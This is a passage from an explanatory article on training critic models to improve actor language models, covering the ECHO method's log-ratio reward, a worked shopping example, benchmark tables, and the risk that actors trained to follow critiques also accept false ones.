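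Several methods therefore score a critique by the revision that follows it. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards the critic according to how much the actor's answer improves after revision. *RefCritic* (2025) gives the critic one reward for judging the answer correctly and another for improving it. *RefCritic* also found that fine-tuning on example critiques was not enough by itself.

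ECHO, the method in Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *No More Stale Feedback*, also trains the actor at the same time. The actor attempts a task, and a scoring program rates the attempt from 0 to 1. The critic sees the attempt and its score, and writes eight separate critiques. For each one, the actor starts the task again with only the original request and that critique in its prompt. If the first attempt scored $s_o$ and the new one $s_r$, the critic's reward is

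$$r_c = \ln\left(\frac{1 - s_o + 0.1}{1 - s_r + 0.1}\right)$$

Because of the logarithm, the same gain in score gets a larger reward when the attempt is already good. Raising the score from 0.10 to 0.15 gives a reward of 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 gives 0.29. A critique that makes the result worse gets a negative reward.

#### One training example from draft to reward

In this invented example, the actor must buy a blue cotton shirt in medium for under $30. It buys a cotton shirt at the right price but in the wrong colour and size, and scores 0.5. The example uses four critiques instead of eight. The last two columns show the training signals after GRPO compares the four results.

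| Critique | New score | Critic's reward | Signal to critic | Signal to actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the selected options against the request before buying | 0.8 | 0.69 | +1.64 | +1.54 |
| Search more carefully | 0.5 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.14 |
| Compare more products | 0.5 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.14 |
| Look for a lower price | 0.3 | −0.29 | −1.08 | −1.26 |

The first reward is $\ln(0.6/0.3) = \ln 2$, or about 0.69. Training makes the critic more likely to write the first critique about this attempt, and the actor more likely to respond to that critique the same way. The other three critiques become less likely.

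This comparison weakens part of the reward's design. All the critiques in a group concern the same first attempt, so that attempt's score cancels out when the program subtracts the group's average. The signal then depends only on which new attempts scored best. Even if every critique made the result worse, the least harmful one would still get a positive signal.

#### What ECHO achieved

Li, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B on WebShop, ScienceWorld, ALFWorld's household tasks, and DeepSearch, which involves searching for answers to open questions. In each case, the actor and the critic started from the same model. The researchers also repeated the training with a frozen critic, which didn't learn as the actor changed.

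| Task | 4B, GRPO | 4B, frozen critic | 4B, ECHO | 7B, GRPO | 7B, frozen critic | 7B, ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 | 83.6 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| ScienceWorld | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 | 81.2 | 72.2 | 85.6 |
| DeepSearch | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 | 42.3 | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Average | 70.6 | 69.5 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 73.0 | 79.0 |

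ECHO beat GRPO by 7.3 points on average with the smaller model and 4.9 with the larger one, but took 11 to 25% longer to train. The paper doesn't specify whether the critic was used in the final tests, so the gains could come from better first attempts, better use of criticism or both.

A separate experiment did measure the effect of using critiques at run time. Late in training, the actor's second attempt at a WebShop task scored 7.5 points higher than its first when it had a critique, but only 0.2 points higher without one. On ScienceWorld, the gains were 3.8 points with a critique and 0.3 without.

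Training only the critic was much less effective, because a good critic can't make up for an actor that hasn't learned the task. Qwen3-4B averaged 20.2 on the four tasks with the method from *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, which leaves the actor unchanged. It averaged 7.8 untrained and 70.6 when GRPO trained the actor without a critic.

### Whether a frozen critic loses value

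Updating the critic gave better results than freezing it in all eight comparisons. The frozen critic still matched or beat GRPO in five of the eight, so its advice wasn't always harmful. Its lower averages come mostly from ScienceWorld, where it scored about 9 to 11 points below GRPO.

These scores don't prove that the critic went out of date. It appears to have been the untrained starting model, so it may have given poor advice from the beginning. Training a critic for half the run and then freezing it would distinguish between the two explanations.

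Other evidence supports the idea that a critic needs to keep up with the actor as it learns. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the causes of failed attempts from early, middle and late in training, and the most common causes changed over time. On WebShop, training with the frozen critic went well at first but slowed later, which is consistent with its advice becoming less relevant.

The updated critic's advice also became more specific. On WebShop, general guidance fell from 62% of its critiques early in training to 9% late in training, while critiques that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. Over the same period, the share of new attempts that addressed the problem raised in the critique rose from 75% to 95%. These figures also rely on Gemini's judgements and exclude cases it labelled unclear.

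A builder who upgrades or retrains the actor should therefore test the critic again on the new actor's mistakes, even if the critic hasn't changed. The test should compare revisions that use the critic's advice with retries that don't.

### The risk of training an actor to obey

An actor that learns to follow criticism may also follow it when it is wrong, so the value of this training depends on how often the critic is right. Suppose an actor repairs its answer after 30% of correct rejections and breaks a right answer after 10% of false alarms, and training raises these rates to 60% and 40%. If 80% of the critic's rejections are correct, the net gain per 100 rejections rises from 22 right answers to 40. If only 40% are correct, it falls from 6 to zero.

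The way these methods collect their data could make this worse. MulFeRL gives feedback only after every answer in a group has failed. Song and colleagues normally end an exchange once the answer is right. ECHO's critic sees the official score and is instructed to offer no advice on a perfect attempt. In all three, the actor rarely or never practises keeping a right answer when a critic objects, which it will need to do in an ordinary loop, where the critic doesn't see the score.

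CGI's training data can include some runs in which the actor rightly disregards a critique, because the critic comments on good proposals as well as bad ones and CGI keeps every run that succeeds. SCoRe's penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one also discourages needless changes, although the model is reviewing its own answer rather than responding to a critic's mistaken argument.

Bad criticism can hurt an actor that hasn't been specially trained to follow it. In the CGI study, the actor fine-tuned on expert runs averaged 51.7 alone and 34.1 when it criticised its own proposals. The same actor's WebShop score fell from 76.1 to 55.7 when GPT-4o was the critic. The main results include the CGI-trained actor only with the trained critic, so they don't show whether CGI training would have made these losses larger or smaller.

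The MulFeRL study measures the related risk that poor feedback during training damages the model's first answers. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with feedback from GPT-4o and from a much weaker model, Qwen3-1.7B. For comparison, GRPO without feedback scored 61.2%.

| Training method | Feedback from GPT-4o | Feedback from Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO (a form of self-distillation) | 61.5% | 57.9% |
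| Feedback modelling | 62.8% | 58.4% |
| Critique-GRPO | 63.7% | 58.2% |
| MulFeRL | 68.4% | 61.3% |

With the weak critic, the first three methods did about 3 points worse than training without any feedback. MulFeRL lost its advantage but did no worse than GRPO, probably because it learns from a revised group only if a checker confirms that at least one answer is right. Advice that produces no right answers therefore has no effect on the model. This protects the training, but the results don't measure whether the trained actor would give up a right answer under false criticism.

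A builder can train an actor to judge criticism by including correct drafts paired with plausible but mistaken critiques in the training data, and rewarding the final result whether or not the actor changed the draft. Tanveer's actor accepted most correct rejections and resisted most false ones, which suggests that a model can learn to do both. Before and after training, the builder should measure how often the actor fixes a wrong draft after correct criticism and how often it breaks a correct one after a false alarm. If both rates rise by similar amounts, the actor has probably become more compliant without getting better at judging criticism, and it will need a critic that raises few false alarms.
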